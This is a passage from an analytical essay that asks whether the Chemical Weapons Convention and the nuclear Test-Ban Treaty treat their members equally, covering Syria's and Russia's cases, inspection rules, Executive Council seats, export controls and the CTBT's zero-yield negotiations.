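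According to Fadel Abdulghany's *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights in the Organisation for the Prohibition*, the team reported in April 2020 that there were reasonable grounds to believe the Syrian air force had dropped sarin twice on the town of Al-Lataminah in March 2017, and chlorine on its hospital. The Executive Council inferred that Syria's declaration had been incomplete, since Syria could not have used sarin in 2017 if it had given up everything in 2014. It gave the government 90 days to declare the facilities behind the attacks and all remaining weapons, and to resolve the open issues. Syria did none of this, and in April 2021, four years after the attacks, the Conference suspended its rights to vote, stand for election to the Council and hold office. The OPCW had never before imposed such a penalty on a member, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

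The penalty was mild, since Syria remained a member with all its obligations and could still attend meetings and circulate documents. In November 2023 the Conference went further and recommended that members limit sales of certain chemicals and equipment to Syria. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Damascus 'Rejects' Watchdog Vote Curbing Chemical Exports to Syria* reports that the government rejected the decision. Outside the treaty, the United States fired missiles at Syria in April 2017 and again, with Britain and France, a year later. None of these measures led Syria to submit a complete declaration.

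After rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad in December 2024, the new authorities let OPCW teams visit suspected sites, interview former weapons experts and copy thousands of pages of documents. In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets, some of them the type that Assad's forces had used at Ghouta, near Damascus, in 2013, according to Global Issues' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). Syria amended its declaration in June. In August it destroyed 42 of the bombs, the first verified destruction of declared chemical weapons in the country since 2014, according to the Syrian state news agency (Ibrahim, 2026, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*). The agency announced the destruction of a first chemical missile on 26 November (Shatta, 2026, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*).

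Much work remains in Syria. Seventy-five undeclared cylinders disappeared from a site near Aleppo before the OPCW could account for them, and the Syrian army has opened an investigation. Syria also lacks equipment and trained staff for the work, so the OPCW has drawn up a list of its needs for states willing to help. Abdulghany reports that the Director-General estimated the additional needs for 2027 at about 12.3 million euros.

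The members restored Syria's rights before all this was done. The 2021 decision had required Syria to complete every measure the Council had requested before its rights could be restored. In November 2025 the Conference let the Council restore them on the basis of progress alone, adding in *Reinstatement of the Rights and Privileges of the Syrian Arab Republic* (2025) that this "does not create any precedent". The Council did so by consensus on 9 July 2026, on a proposal from Qatar with 66 co-sponsors, while 19 issues were still open. This was a sensible reward for a government that was opening its predecessor's stores, and it did not change Syria's duties. But it makes the penalty look more like a judgement on the government in Damascus than a fixed consequence of unfinished disarmament.

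### Russia

Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile on 27 September 2017. Over five months later, in the English city of Salisbury, someone put a nerve agent on the door handle of Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer who had spied for Britain. Skripal and his daughter Yulia survived, but a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, later died after handling a discarded bottle of the poison. The agent was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that the Soviet Union had developed and Russia had never declared. OPCW laboratories confirmed Britain's identification. Britain blamed the Russian state, which denied responsibility.

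In response, the Conference added the Novichok agents to Schedule 1 in 2019, with effect from June 2020. A Novichok put on a door handle to poison someone was already a chemical weapon under the treaty's purpose-based definition, but listing the agents made any laboratory that produces them subject to the strictest rules on declaration and inspection.

In August 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny fell ill on a flight from Siberia, and the OPCW later confirmed that a Novichok-type nerve agent was the cause. Britain and 44 other members raised the case at the Executive Council in October 2021, and 55 states made a joint statement about it at that year's Conference, according to The Trench's *OPCW*. Navalny died in a Russian prison in February 2024. Two years later, the United Kingdom (2026) told the Executive Council that five European governments had concluded that the cause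 was epibatidine, a lethal toxin. The treaty's definition of chemical weapons covers poisons of any origin, so if the five governments are right, his death also involved the use of a chemical weapon.

Russia has lost influence at the OPCW but kept its formal rights. It lost its seat on the Executive Council in 2023 and has failed to regain it. In November 2025 it received 51 votes, against 107 for Slovakia and 122 for Slovenia, according to TASS's *Russia unable to regain OPCW Executive Council seat*. A year later it received 46 and lost to Poland and Estonia, the Ukrainian agency UNN (2026) reports. Its ambassador, Vladimir Tarabrin, complained that states with shared military and political interests now hold more than a third of the Council's seats (Telyashev, 2026, for the Russian broadcaster Vesti). Russia can still stand for election and vote in the Conference, unlike Syria after 2021.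 Separately from the treaty, the European Union has its own sanctions for the use of chemical weapons, which it extended in October 2026 for another five years, according to BlackSeaNews.

Russia's veto explains only part of the difference. It makes referral to the Security Council useless, since Russia could block any action against itself as it did for Syria. But Russia has no veto in the OPCW, where the Conference could suspend it by the procedure used against Syria in 2021. Suspension requires two-thirds of the members voting for or against. If the 46 states that supported Russia's candidacy in 2026 all opposed a suspension, 92 would have to vote for it, and only 87 voted to suspend Syria. Many governments that will vote for another candidate in a secret ballot would probably hesitate to punish a nuclear power in public. They might also doubt that suspension would help, since it did little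 to change Assad's behaviour.

There are better reasons for treating the cases differently. Syria's air force attacked towns and hospitals over several years, and the OPCW's investigators identified it as responsible. The Russian cases involve a handful of victims, and the accusation against the Russian state comes from other governments. These reasons would be stronger if Russia faced the same kind of investigation, but the OPCW's Investigation and Identification Team has a mandate only for attacks in Syria. Other members can ask the OPCW to help identify the culprits of an attack on their own territory, but Navalny was poisoned in Russia both times, so Russia would have to make the request.

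The CWC therefore does not pass on the seventh question. Its members treated states that were late in destroying declared weapons, including Libya and the United States, much alike, but they have not responded consistently to alleged use. The Security Council's veto and governments' reluctance to act against a powerful state are more to blame than the convention itself, which exempts nobody from suspension. Drafters of a new treaty can keep a veto out of its own institutions, as the CWC's negotiators did, but they cannot write a rule that would oblige members to vote against Russia.

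## Inspecting, voting and trading under the same rules

Even CWC members that had nothing to destroy have yearly duties. They report on their chemical plants, let inspectors in, pay a share of the costs and follow the treaty's trade rules. The duties are worded the same for every member, but they are much heavier for a country with hundreds of chemical plants than for one with none.

### Which chemicals, and how much of them

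The convention lists the most worrying chemicals in three schedules. According to the Arms Control Association, Schedule 1 chemicals pose a high risk and have little peaceful use, Schedule 2 chemicals pose a significant risk and have no large-scale commercial use, and Schedule 3 chemicals are usually made in bulk by industry. Thiodiglycol, in Schedule 2, is used to make inks, dyes and mustard gas. Phosgene, in Schedule 3, killed soldiers in the First World War and is now a raw material for plastics. No member, however large, may hold more than one tonne of Schedule 1 chemicals in total.

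The rules also cover plants that make large amounts of organic chemicals not listed in the Convention's schedules, such as urea for fertiliser. Most of these plants are of no military interest, but some have equipment that could make more dangerous chemicals.

A company whose output exceeds a declaration threshold must report that output to its government, which sends the figures to the OPCW. Inspectors can visit a plant only if it also exceeds an inspection threshold, which is usually higher. Both thresholds are the same in every member state. The treaty's verification annex lists the declaration thresholds, and India's CWC National Authority, which carries out the treaty there, publishes the inspection thresholds for Indian companies.

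| Chemicals | Declare above (per year) | Open to inspection above (per year) |
|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 100 grams, for research and medical laboratories | All declared facilities |
| Schedule 2: the incapacitating agent BZ | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2: other toxic chemicals | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2: ingredients for weapons | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
| Schedule 3 | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
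| Unscheduled organic chemicals | 200 tonnes, or 30 if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes |

### Where the inspectors go

On a routine visit, inspectors check that a plant's activities match its declaration. They report in confidence to the OPCW's Director-General. If anything is uncertain, the Director-General asks the government to clear it up and must tell the Executive Council if the government cannot. OPCW (2025) recorded no uncertainties in 2024. The most common problem was paperwork, and after 108 of the 200 industry visits the inspectors recommended that governments add information to their declarations. Three visits were to plants below the inspection threshold that were listed only because of mistakes in the declarations.

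The table shows how the visits were distributed in 2024. The last column gives the average time between visits to a site if the OPCW kept up that year's rate.

| Kind of site | Sites open to inspection | States that have them | Visits in 2024 | Average interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | 28 | 24 | 11 | 2.5 years |
| Schedule 2 | 229 | 24 | 42 | 5.5 years |
| Schedule 3 | 374 | 31 | 10 | 37 years |
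| Unscheduled | 4,441 | 80 | 137 | 32 years |
| All | 5,072 | 80 | 200 | 25 years |

The 5,072 industrial sites subject to inspection were in 80 member countries, so the other 113 members had none. Only 24 members had sites handling the more sensitive Schedule 2 chemicals. An inspection at one of these sites took 18 inspector-days on average, compared with eight at an unscheduled plant.

But the rules also protect the largest industries. The annex limits a country's yearly inspections of Schedule 3 and unscheduled plants to three plus 5 percent of the number it has declared, with a maximum of 20. A country with 20 such plants can therefore receive four inspections a year, or one for every five plants, while a country with 1,000 can receive only 20, or one for every fifty. The software that picks these sites at random also gives weight to an even geographical spread. As a result, a country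 with a large chemical industry receives more inspections than one with a small industry, but each of its plants may be less likely to be inspected.

This is still much closer to equal treatment than the NPT's safeguards. An American plant and a Brazilian plant that make the same amount of the same chemical are under the same rules, and a country that closes its chemical plants receives no more routine inspections. On routine inspections, the CWC passes the third question, with a reservation about the ceiling of 20.

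### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections cover only sites that a government has declared. For undeclared sites, the treaty relies on challenge inspections, which any member may request anywhere on another member's territory. Dorn and Scott (1995), in *The Compliance Provisions in the Chemical Weapons Convention*, observed that Iraq could in theory request an inspection of the Pentagon if both countries were members.

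The requesting state needs nobody's approval. As OPCW's *Executive Council* explains, stopping the inspection takes a three-quarters majority of the Council, or 31 of its 41 members. They have 12 hours to decide that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty, and neither the accuser nor the accused may vote. Eleven members can therefore let an inspection go ahead simply by not voting to stop it. (The CTBT has the opposite rule, under which an inspection needs a vote to begin.)

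The United States first proposed inspections "anytime, anywhere" in the 1980s. According to Dorn and Scott, the United States and some other governments backed away after considering which of their own secrets the inspections might reveal. The compromise was managed access, under which inspectors get to the site but may have to negotiate over what they see inside it. The host can cover equipment, lock away papers or offer other evidence that a closed room contains nothing prohibited.

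No member is known to have requested a challenge inspection since the treaty entered into force in 1997, and the OPCW recorded none in 2024. The United States has for years accused Russia and Iran of violating the convention, but it has not asked for an inspection of either.

Governments likely have several reasons for not requesting challenge inspections. A government that asks for one has to give its grounds, which may expose an informant or reveal what its satellites can detect. If the inspectors find nothing, the accused state is nearly cleared, and it has up to 108 hours after they land in the country before it must let them into the site. It can also retaliate by requesting an inspection of one of the accuser's secret sites. And governments have found less hostile ways to involve the OPCW. In 2024 Ukraine invited OPCW experts to look into an incident near the front line and gave them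 a grenade shell and two soil samples, in which two laboratories found the tear gas CS. Ukraine did not need to make a formal accusation or get Russia's consent. The long disuse probably also deters governments, since the first to request a challenge inspection would be doing something nobody has done in almost thirty years.

Fiji and the United States have the same right to request an inspection, but the right is less useful to Fiji. Fiji has no spy satellites to find suspicious sites and has more to fear from angering a powerful state, and treaty wording can do little about either disadvantage.

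### The American exceptions

In October 1998 the US Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act, which made the treaty's prohibitions binding on people in the United States and set the terms for inspections there. One section lets the president refuse an inspection of any American facility if the inspection "may pose a threat to the national security interests of the United ...". Another forbids sending inspection samples to a laboratory outside the country. If the owner of a site does not consent to a challenge inspection, the government must first get a criminal search warrant from a judge, which requires probable cause.

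According to the Congressional Research Service (2002), the Senate Judiciary Committee added the refusal and the sample rule by amendment to protect national security and companies' trade secrets. Supporters of the treaty hoped to revise them when the House and Senate reconciled their versions, but Congress put the Senate text unchanged into a huge spending bill.

A president might reasonably want the power to refuse an inspection as a last resort. The United States has many secret military sites that have nothing to do with chemistry, and a hostile government could request an inspection of one just to see inside. The Council's vote is weak protection, since 31 members would have to side with the United States within 12 hours.

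Managed access already deals with this problem. For instance, it lets the host hide an aircraft's design while showing that the hangar contains no nerve gas. Issues in Science and Technology's *Stay the Course on Chemical Weapons Ban* reports that the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and the chemical industry had all accepted the treaty's inspection measures. The objections came from members of Congress.

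American law lets the president refuse a CWC inspection on grounds of national security. If Iran passed a similar law, Washington would surely take it as a sign that Iran had something to hide. A state cannot use its own legislation to excuse a breach of a treaty, so an American refusal would still violate the CWC. But by passing the law, the United States has signalled in advance that it may refuse, which has much the same effect as the reservations that Article XXII forbids.

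The rule on samples has a better justification, because a few drops from a reactor can reveal a company's process to a competitor. It also seldom matters, since inspectors bring their own analytical equipment and only six of the 200 industry visits in 2024 involved taking and analysing samples. But the Issues article argues that when inspectors do need an outside laboratory, its analysis may be crucial to establishing whether a country has cheated. Other governments would then have to accept a finding about an American site that came entirely from laboratories in the United States.

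The Congressional Research Service reports that supporters of the treaty feared other countries would adopt similar provisions. How far any have done so is uncertain. There has been no challenge inspection for a government to refuse, so the damage so far is mostly to the principle that every member has the same obligations. Still, the United States seems to have lost more than it gained. The president got little protection that managed access did not already offer, and the country lost the standing to object if another member claims the same power.

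### Seats, votes and payments

Every member of the OPCW has one vote in the Conference, which meets once a year and decides important matters by two-thirds of those voting if it cannot reach consensus. The Executive Council runs the organisation between meetings. Under *Article VIII* of the convention, the Council's 41 members serve two-year terms and have one vote each, and important decisions need two-thirds of the whole Council, or 28 votes. Dorn and Scott explain that the negotiators left out any veto because developing countries objected to organisations dominated by the major powers.

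States' chances of getting onto the Council are less equal. Each region has a fixed number of seats, and some of these go "as a rule" to the countries with the region's most significant chemical industries.

| Region | Seats | Of these, for large chemical industries |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 9 | 3 |
| Asia | 9 | 4 |
| Eastern Europe | 5 | 1 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 7 | 3 |
| Western Europe and others | 10 | 5 |
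| Asia or Latin America, in turn | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 41 | 16 |

If the same 16 countries always held the industry seats, the other 177 members would share 25 seats, and each would serve an average of about two years in every 14. The regional quotas are also uneven. The Western group, which includes the United States, has about 30 members and ten seats, while Africa has more than 50 members and nine seats.

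The usual justification for the industry seats is that countries with many chemical plants receive most of the inspections and should have a steady say in how the OPCW conducts them. This argument is reasonable, and a country can qualify for a seat by building up its chemical industry, whereas no other country can join the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states. The seats are only "quasi-permanent", as Dorn and Scott call them, since a country can lose one.

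By most measures, Russia has the largest chemical industry in Eastern Europe and so the natural claim to that region's one industry seat. In November 2023, according to Interfax's *Russia loses seat on OPCW Executive Council following vote*, the Conference elected Ukraine, Poland and Lithuania instead. Telyashev reports that after Russia's latest defeat, in November 2026, its ambassador said the situation in effect changes the convention's principles. He has a point about what the negotiators intended, but the words "as a rule" allow exceptions, and Article VIII also requires regional groups to consider factors other than industry.

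The members have not agreed on what the election rules require. A working group on the subject could not recommend anything because of a "strong divergence of views", and the Conference extended the group's mandate for another year, according to OPCW's *Report of the Thirtieth Session of the Conference of the States Parties* (2025).

Elections elsewhere are usually calmer because each region agrees on its candidates beforehand, but no state is guaranteed a seat. In November 2026 Sudan dropped out of the African line-up for the term that begins in May 2027, while the Council was examining allegations that its army had used chemical weapons such as chlorine. allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan* (2026) reports that Tanzania and Tunisia replaced Sudan and Rwanda. Rwanda faced no such allegations, so ordinary rotation may explain part of the change. A great power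 also cannot keep a rival out on its own. The Conference elected Iran to the Council in 2025 even though the United States dissociated itself from the decision.

The CWC treats its members most equally in its rules for amendments. An amendment to the treaty's articles needs the votes of a majority of all members and fails if any member votes against it, according to *Fundamental Provisions* by India's CWC National Authority. Every member therefore has the veto that the NPT reserves for five states. Because this makes the articles almost impossible to change, the treaty has an easier procedure for technical changes to its annexes.

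Members share the OPCW's costs according to the United Nations scale, which charges richer countries more, with small adjustments for differences in membership. On that scale the United States now pays 22 percent and China about 20 percent, while the poorest countries pay 0.001 percent each. Every member has one vote in the Conference, unlike at the World Bank, where members that contribute more get more votes. The United States and China therefore provide over two-fifths of the money but have two of the 193 votes. A member whose arrears reach two full years of contributions loses its vote, unless the Conference accepts that the failure to pay was beyond its control.

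The CWC passes on the fourth question as far as the votes themselves are concerned. Some countries get to vote in the Council more often than others, but this privilege is modest compared with a veto.

### The promise of free trade

Many countries had no chemical weapons and no enemy likely to use them. The negotiators offered these countries Article XI, which promises that the treaty will not hamper their economic or technological development. Members must not maintain restrictions among themselves that are "incompatible with the obligations undertaken under this Convention" and would impede trade in chemicals, or the spread of chemical knowledge, for peaceful purposes. *Article XI of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Zanders and French, 1999) argued that this article may be the only reason for many developing countries without serious security rivals to join.

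The Australia Group predates the convention. Australia convened it in 1985, after Iraq made poison gas with ingredients from Western companies. The group has no treaty and no powers of its own. About forty governments agree on lists of chemicals, biological agents and equipment, including corrosion-resistant reactors and pumps, and each requires its exporters to get a licence for them. If one government refuses a sale, the others agree to consult it before approving a similar one. Members often apply looser rules to exports to each other. The United States, for example, waives the licence for many of the listed chemicals when the buyer is in another member country.

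As a result, two countries in equally good standing under the CWC can face different rules when they want to buy the same pump. Iran, Cuba and other developing countries have objected to this for decades. They argue that Article XI forbids such controls, that OPCW inspections already show whether a member is honest, and that a small club of mostly rich exporters has no right to judge the rest. They can also point out that the group still has its controls, although it promised in August 1992, when the treaty was almost finished, to review them with the aim of removing them for countries that complied fully with the convention. Australia's ambassador O'Sullivan made that promise to the Geneva conference on the group's behalf.

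The exporters answer that Article XI bans only restrictions that are incompatible with the treaty, and that Article I forbids them to help anyone make chemical weapons. A government could break Article I by selling a chemical reactor to a country it suspects of making them. The exporters add that a licence requirement is not an embargo and that most applications succeed. Syria's record partly supports them, because it shows that a country can belong to the CWC and still use gas.

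Some OPCW figures support the exporters too. For 2023, 807 transfers of Schedule 2 and 3 chemicals between members were large enough to need declaring, and in 567 of them (70 percent) the two countries' figures did not match. Many of the mismatches probably come from differences in bookkeeping, but a system that cannot reconcile most of the larger shipments is not yet ready to replace national export controls. Those controls have hardly closed the market, since 124 members traded some 569,000 tonnes of Schedule 3 chemicals that year. These totals leave out equipment, sales that governments refused and sales that buyers never bothered to propose.

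India used to be one of the group's leading critics and called such arrangements discriminatory, but it joined in January 2018. National interest probably played a large part in that decision, as it did in India's rejection of the NPT. The remaining critics lost an ally with a large chemical industry.

The dispute has since become routine. In 2011 the Conference agreed on a framework for carrying out Article XI, and the OPCW reports on it every year. At the Conference of November 2025, Iran, Cuba, Venezuela, China and Russia spoke on the article, as did the United States, Britain, Australia and the European Union, but India did not. The members then took note of the annual report and went on to the next item. Developing countries mostly get training, which is useful but is not the freer trade promised in Article XI. In 2024 the OPCW ran 97 courses and other activities for 2,765 experts from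 all regions.

The CWC's rules would pass the sixth question, because the only countries they deliberately discriminate against in trade are those that have not joined. Members may not sell these countries Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals, and may sell them Schedule 3 chemicals only with a certificate about their final use. In practice the treaty fails the question, because members do not trade with each other on equal terms and nothing in the convention has made them do so.

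### What a drafter can do

The ceiling on routine visits is the easiest of these problems to fix. A new treaty could inspect the same percentage of sites in every country, with no maximum. The countries with the largest industries would resist this, and they pay most of the budget, so drafters may have to settle for a higher ceiling.

Challenge inspections need a way to start without one member accusing another. The treaty could let the inspectorate visit a few undeclared sites every year, chosen at random across all members, as the OPCW already chooses ordinary chemical plants. No government would have to reveal its intelligence or risk retaliation, and members would get used to such visits before a serious case arose. Defence ministries would object, so the treaty would need detailed rules about what a host may conceal from inspectors. Any member should still be able to demand an inspection,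 and only a large majority should be able to stop it, as under the CWC.

A ban on reservations will not stop a parliament from writing its own exceptions afterwards. A drafter can state that no national authority may refuse access, and can require each country to submit its implementing law for review before taking a seat on the council. A simple compromise on samples is for inspectors to divide each one, leave one sealed part in the country and send the others to two foreign laboratories that the inspected state chooses from an approved list. It is doubtful that the US Senate would have approved the CWC on such terms, and a drafter might reasonably accept the sample rule to get the United States to join. Letting a state refuse an inspection is a much worse concession, because it removes the only means of checking a site that a government has chosen to hide.

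The provision on the council should replace "as a rule" with a published measure of industry and a clear statement of when a region may pass over the country that ranks first. A guaranteed seat would be more predictable, but it would have prevented the members from replacing Russia in 2023, so it seems better to leave the seats open to election and state this plainly.

Trade is the hardest to put under the same rules, since no treaty can make a government sell a reactor to a country it distrusts. A treaty can at least set a procedure for disputes over refused sales. Members would agree on one control list in an annex. An exporter that refused a sale to another member would have to notify the organisation and give a reason in confidence, and the buyer could ask the council to review the refusal. Suspicious exporters would still refuse some sales, but they would have to defend each refusal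 to the council, where the buyer's allies also vote.

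## Banning nuclear tests when some states have already tested

A state can destroy its stock of nerve gas, but it keeps what it has learned from nuclear tests. When the CTBT opened for signature in 1996, the United States had the results of more than a thousand nuclear explosions, and most countries had none. A ban that took effect for every state on the same day would still leave some knowing far more about nuclear weapons than others.

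Article I of the Test-Ban Treaty places the same duties on every party, whether or not it has tested nuclear weapons before. Each party undertakes not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion or any other ..." and to prevent any such explosion anywhere under its control. It also agrees not to cause, encourage or take part in one elsewhere.

The Test-Ban Treaty does not define a nuclear explosion, and at first this was deliberate. The talks began in January 1994 in the Conference on Disarmament, a standing body in Geneva that works by consensus. *Unfinished Business* (Johnson 2009) reports that the United States, Russia and Britain hoped to continue very small explosions and wanted a text vague enough to allow them. In June 1995 India proposed a definition that would have banned any release of nuclear energy caused by compressing nuclear material "by chemical explosive or other means".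 Australian, British and German diplomats derided it. As drafted, it would have outlawed laboratory fusion research, which interested India itself, while leaving room for explosions with a civilian purpose. India offered to revise the text, but the Western delegations did not accept.

The five nuclear-weapon states have since come to interpret the treaty as a "zero yield" ban, which prohibits every nuclear explosion, however small. According to the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), they all understand the ban to cover any test that produces a self-sustaining chain reaction. But this understanding rests on their public statements and is not written in the treaty.

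### The exemptions each nuclear power wanted

For the first year and a half, the five discussed among themselves which small explosions the treaty should leave alone. They never raised the figures openly in the Conference, but reports of their talks reached other delegations. Johnson gives these yields, measured by the weight of TNT that would release the same energy:

| State | Yield it wanted to exempt | Other exceptions it sought |
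|---|---|---|
| United States | 1.8 kg | An easy way out of the treaty after ten years |
| United Kingdom | About 45 kg | Occasional tests of weapons' safety |
| Russia | Up to 10 tons | None formally |
| France | 100 to 300 tons | A safety test every five or ten years |
| China | None officially; perhaps 500 tons if the others insisted on a limit | Explosions for peaceful purposes |

All these explosions would have been small compared with the Hiroshima bomb, which had a yield of about 15,000 tons, but they would not have been equally harmless. The American figure came from a safety standard that a warhead meets if an accident, such as a fall or a bullet strike, has less than a one-in-a-million chance of producing a yield above 1.8 kg. France's upper figure was more than 150,000 times as large. Thomas Cochran and Christopher Paine, physicists at an American environmental group, calculated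 that tests of 100 to 200 tons would let designers study fusion and partly check new types of warhead.

A limit of this kind would have been unequal even if its wording were the same for every party, because only states with nuclear devices could have used it. Egypt and Iran worried that Israel, which has never joined the NPT, would be one of those states. More and more delegations demanded that the treaty be "non-discriminatory".

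The nuclear powers gave up some of the other exceptions fairly quickly. The United States dropped its proposed right to leave the treaty after ten years at the start of 1995, after its allies objected. Britain and France withdrew their request for safety tests that April, days before the conference on how long to extend the NPT. India and Pakistan had opposed that request, arguing that a state should scrap a weapon if it doubts the weapon's safety.

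The conference made the NPT permanent in May 1995. In return, the members set 1996 as the deadline for a test ban and called on the nuclear-weapon states to exercise "utmost restraint" in the meantime. China tested a bomb four days later. In June the new French president, Jacques Chirac, announced up to eight more tests, and the US defense secretary acknowledged that Washington was considering a treaty that would allow explosions of up to several hundred tons; the Pentagon wanted a limit of 500 tons. Many non-nuclear states felt cheated, because they had just given up their best leverage by agreeing to make the NPT permanent.

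By then they were unlikely to accept any limit above zero. Consumers in several countries boycotted French wine, and American campaigners collected more than 35,000 letters and messages for the government in under two months. On 4 August the US Department of Energy released a study by the JASON group, independent scientists who advise the government, which found that explosions below a kiloton (1,000 tons) would do little to keep existing warheads safe. On 10 August France told the Conference that it would accept Australia's proposed wording, which became Article I, and that it understood this wording to set the limit at zero. The next day President Clinton committed the United States to "a true zero yield ban".

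Johnson gives public protest most of the credit. She had earlier run Greenpeace's test-ban campaign, so she may overstate the protesters' role, and French diplomats prefer to credit France. Disagreement among the five nuclear powers probably mattered as much. No limit suited both the Pentagon and the governments that feared what American laboratories could do with tests of up to 500 tons, and there was no time left to negotiate a number in between.

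Britain accepted a zero-yield ban in September 1995, China by the following March and Russia formally in May 1996. Clinton attached conditions he called safeguards. The United States would keep its weapons laboratories well funded, maintain the ability to resume testing, and consider leaving the treaty if it could no longer vouch for a warhead it regarded as critical. Britain, France and Russia made similar statements about their own arsenals. Every party to the CTBT has the same right to withdraw when its "supreme interests" are at stake, but only a state with warheads can cite their condition as the reason.

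### Peaceful explosions

China held out longest for an exception allowing nuclear explosions for large engineering projects. The United States and the Soviet Union had tried using them this way and given up because of the environmental damage and poor returns. China had no such programme, but its ambassador, Sha Zukang, argued that a populous developing country short of energy and minerals could not permanently renounce a potentially useful technology.

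China first proposed that only the five nuclear-weapon states be allowed to carry out peaceful nuclear explosions, with international monitoring. This would have carried the NPT's distinction between nuclear-weapon states and all other states into the test ban. India responded with an amendment to include any state that had already conducted a peaceful nuclear explosion, which is how India described its own 1974 test. The amendment would have benefited only India, and Johnson thinks it was meant partly to embarrass China.

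Iran suggested in February 1996 that the treaty's members be allowed to approve individual explosions by a four-fifths vote. Several governments liked the idea until campaigners pointed out that a nuclear device for digging a canal is practically the same as a bomb. If all members could apply, non-nuclear states would have a reason to design such devices, which the NPT forbids them to make. If only the nuclear powers could apply, their laboratories would have a lawful excuse to keep designing them.

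Canada and China found a compromise. The treaty bans peaceful nuclear explosions along with all others, but any party may ask a review conference to consider allowing them. The conference would have to recommend an amendment by consensus, and adopting the amendment would also require consensus. The text therefore mentions China's request, but in practice any member can block it.

### What the same ban leaves unequal

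The usual count of past tests, which treats explosions set off together as a single test, is as follows.

| State | Tests | First | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | 1945 | 1992 |
| Soviet Union | 715 | 1949 | 1990 |
| France | 210 | 1960 | 1996 |
| United Kingdom | 45 | 1952 | 1991 |
| China | 45 | 1964 | 1996 |
| North Korea | 6 | 2006 | 2017 |
| India | 3 | 1974 | 1998 |
| Pakistan | 2 | 1998 | 1998 |

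The United States and the Soviet Union carried out 85 percent of the 2,056 nuclear tests. A long test record is valuable because designers can check computer models of warheads against real explosions. France valued this data enough to hold a last series of tests despite worldwide protests. Its weapons laboratories did not think they could simulate warheads reliably without more data, so President Chirac carried out six of the eight planned explosions before ending testing for good in January 1996.

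The ban also leaves much experimental work lawful. In a subcritical experiment, scientists use chemical explosives to compress a small amount of plutonium, too little for a self-sustaining chain reaction, to learn how the metal in an ageing warhead behaves. They can also study fusion with powerful lasers and use the results in computer simulations. In November 1995, during the negotiations, the US Department of Energy announced a series of subcritical experiments, which Egypt, Pakistan and Sri Lanka criticised in the Conference.

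Some delegations tried to close these gaps. Indonesia proposed a ban on all weapons testing, including laboratory tests and simulation, but withdrew the proposal in early 1996. Iran wanted states to shut their test sites, and the United States replied that the sites were also research laboratories. Germany and Sweden wanted to ban preparations for a test, but opponents said such a ban would be hard to define and expensive to check. The objection that a ban could not be verified seems sound for simulation, since no inspector could tell what every government's computers were calculating. France promised to dismantle its own test site, and such sites are large, few and visible from space, so the objection seems less convincing for them.

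### India's argument for a timetable

India based its case against the treaty on this inequality. Atal Behari Vajpayee, soon to become prime minister, told a UN committee in October 1995 that refining warheads with new technology after a test ban would violate the spirit of the ban. He wanted the treaty to include a binding commitment to eliminate nuclear weapons within an agreed period. In January 1996 India's ambassador in Geneva, Arundhati Ghose, proposed making a ten-year timetable for disarmament a condition of the treaty's entry into force.

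The argument is roughly that tests produce knowledge that a state keeps. States with the most knowledge can keep maintaining their weapons in the laboratory, and to some extent improve them, while a state with little or no test data cannot lawfully catch up. Without a timetable for eliminating everyone's weapons, the ban therefore fixes each state at the level it had reached when testing stopped. With a timetable, the inequality would at least be temporary, as it was under the CWC.

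India also had a motive for finding fault with the treaty. In December 1995 American newspapers reported apparent preparations for a test in Rajasthan, which the government then seems to have called off. Johnson describes negotiators' growing suspicion that India was looking for a respectable reason to stay out, and it could get one by making a demand that the five were certain to reject. India tested in May 1998, under Vajpayee. An ulterior motive does not make India's argument wrong, however, and others had made much the same one. The Mexican diplomat Miguel Marín Bosch, who chaired the first year of negotiations, complained that the technologically advanced nations ban an activity for everyone once they can do without it themselves.

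### Two replies

Defenders of the treaty can reply that its new burden falls mainly on the states with nuclear weapons. More than 170 non-nuclear members of the NPT had already promised not to make nuclear explosive devices, so they had nothing to test. The CTBT extended the restriction on testing to the five nuclear-weapon states recognized by the NPT.

This account of who gave up what is right for nearly every country, and the efforts of the American, British and French weapons establishments to keep some testing suggest that the sacrifice was real. It was smaller than it looks, though, because the Soviet Union, Britain and the United States had all stopped testing by the end of 1992. The reply also does not work for India, Pakistan and Israel. They were outside the NPT, so a test ban was a new restriction for them too, and India had only a single test to learn from. India's complaint about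 its own position therefore remains unanswered, even if it does not apply to most countries without nuclear weapons.

A second reply is that the ban does hold back the advanced states. The Arms Control Association's *Reinforcing the Prohibition on Nuclear Explosive Testing and the CTBT* (2026), a joint statement by campaign groups, argues that the ban impedes new and more advanced warhead designs. Cochran and Paine's calculations support this, since even 100-ton tests would have helped designers. A military would hesitate to rely on a radically new warhead that nobody had exploded.

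However, the United States can use variations on designs it has already tested, while a state with a handful of tests has far fewer designs to work from. Such a state could probably build a simple fission bomb without testing, as the Americans did with the uranium bomb they dropped on Hiroshima, but it would have much less confidence in a compact thermonuclear warhead. The reply is therefore a good argument that the treaty slows the arms race, but it does little to show that the treaty treats the competitors equally.

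American opponents of new tests have used an argument that supports India's point. Losey (2025) reports in *Experts* that specialists agree other nations would follow if the United States resumed full tests, and would get a chance to catch up on nuclear knowledge. That is a sensible reason for Washington to support the ban, and it presupposes that the ban preserves an American lead.

India was right about what the treaty leaves in place, but its case for a disarmament deadline was much weaker. None of the five nuclear-weapon states was ready in 1996 to promise disarmament by 2006, so a treaty that waited for such a promise would probably never have taken effect, and every state could have gone on testing. The CWC's deadline, by contrast, applied to weapons that its main possessors no longer wanted.

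On the second of the seven questions, about grandfathering, the CTBT passes only in part. No state may keep testing on the ground that it started early, but the early starters keep their data and proven warheads, while latecomers may not carry out the explosions that would give them the same. The treaty leaves this advantage in place, though no article grants it.

### Testing "on an equal basis"

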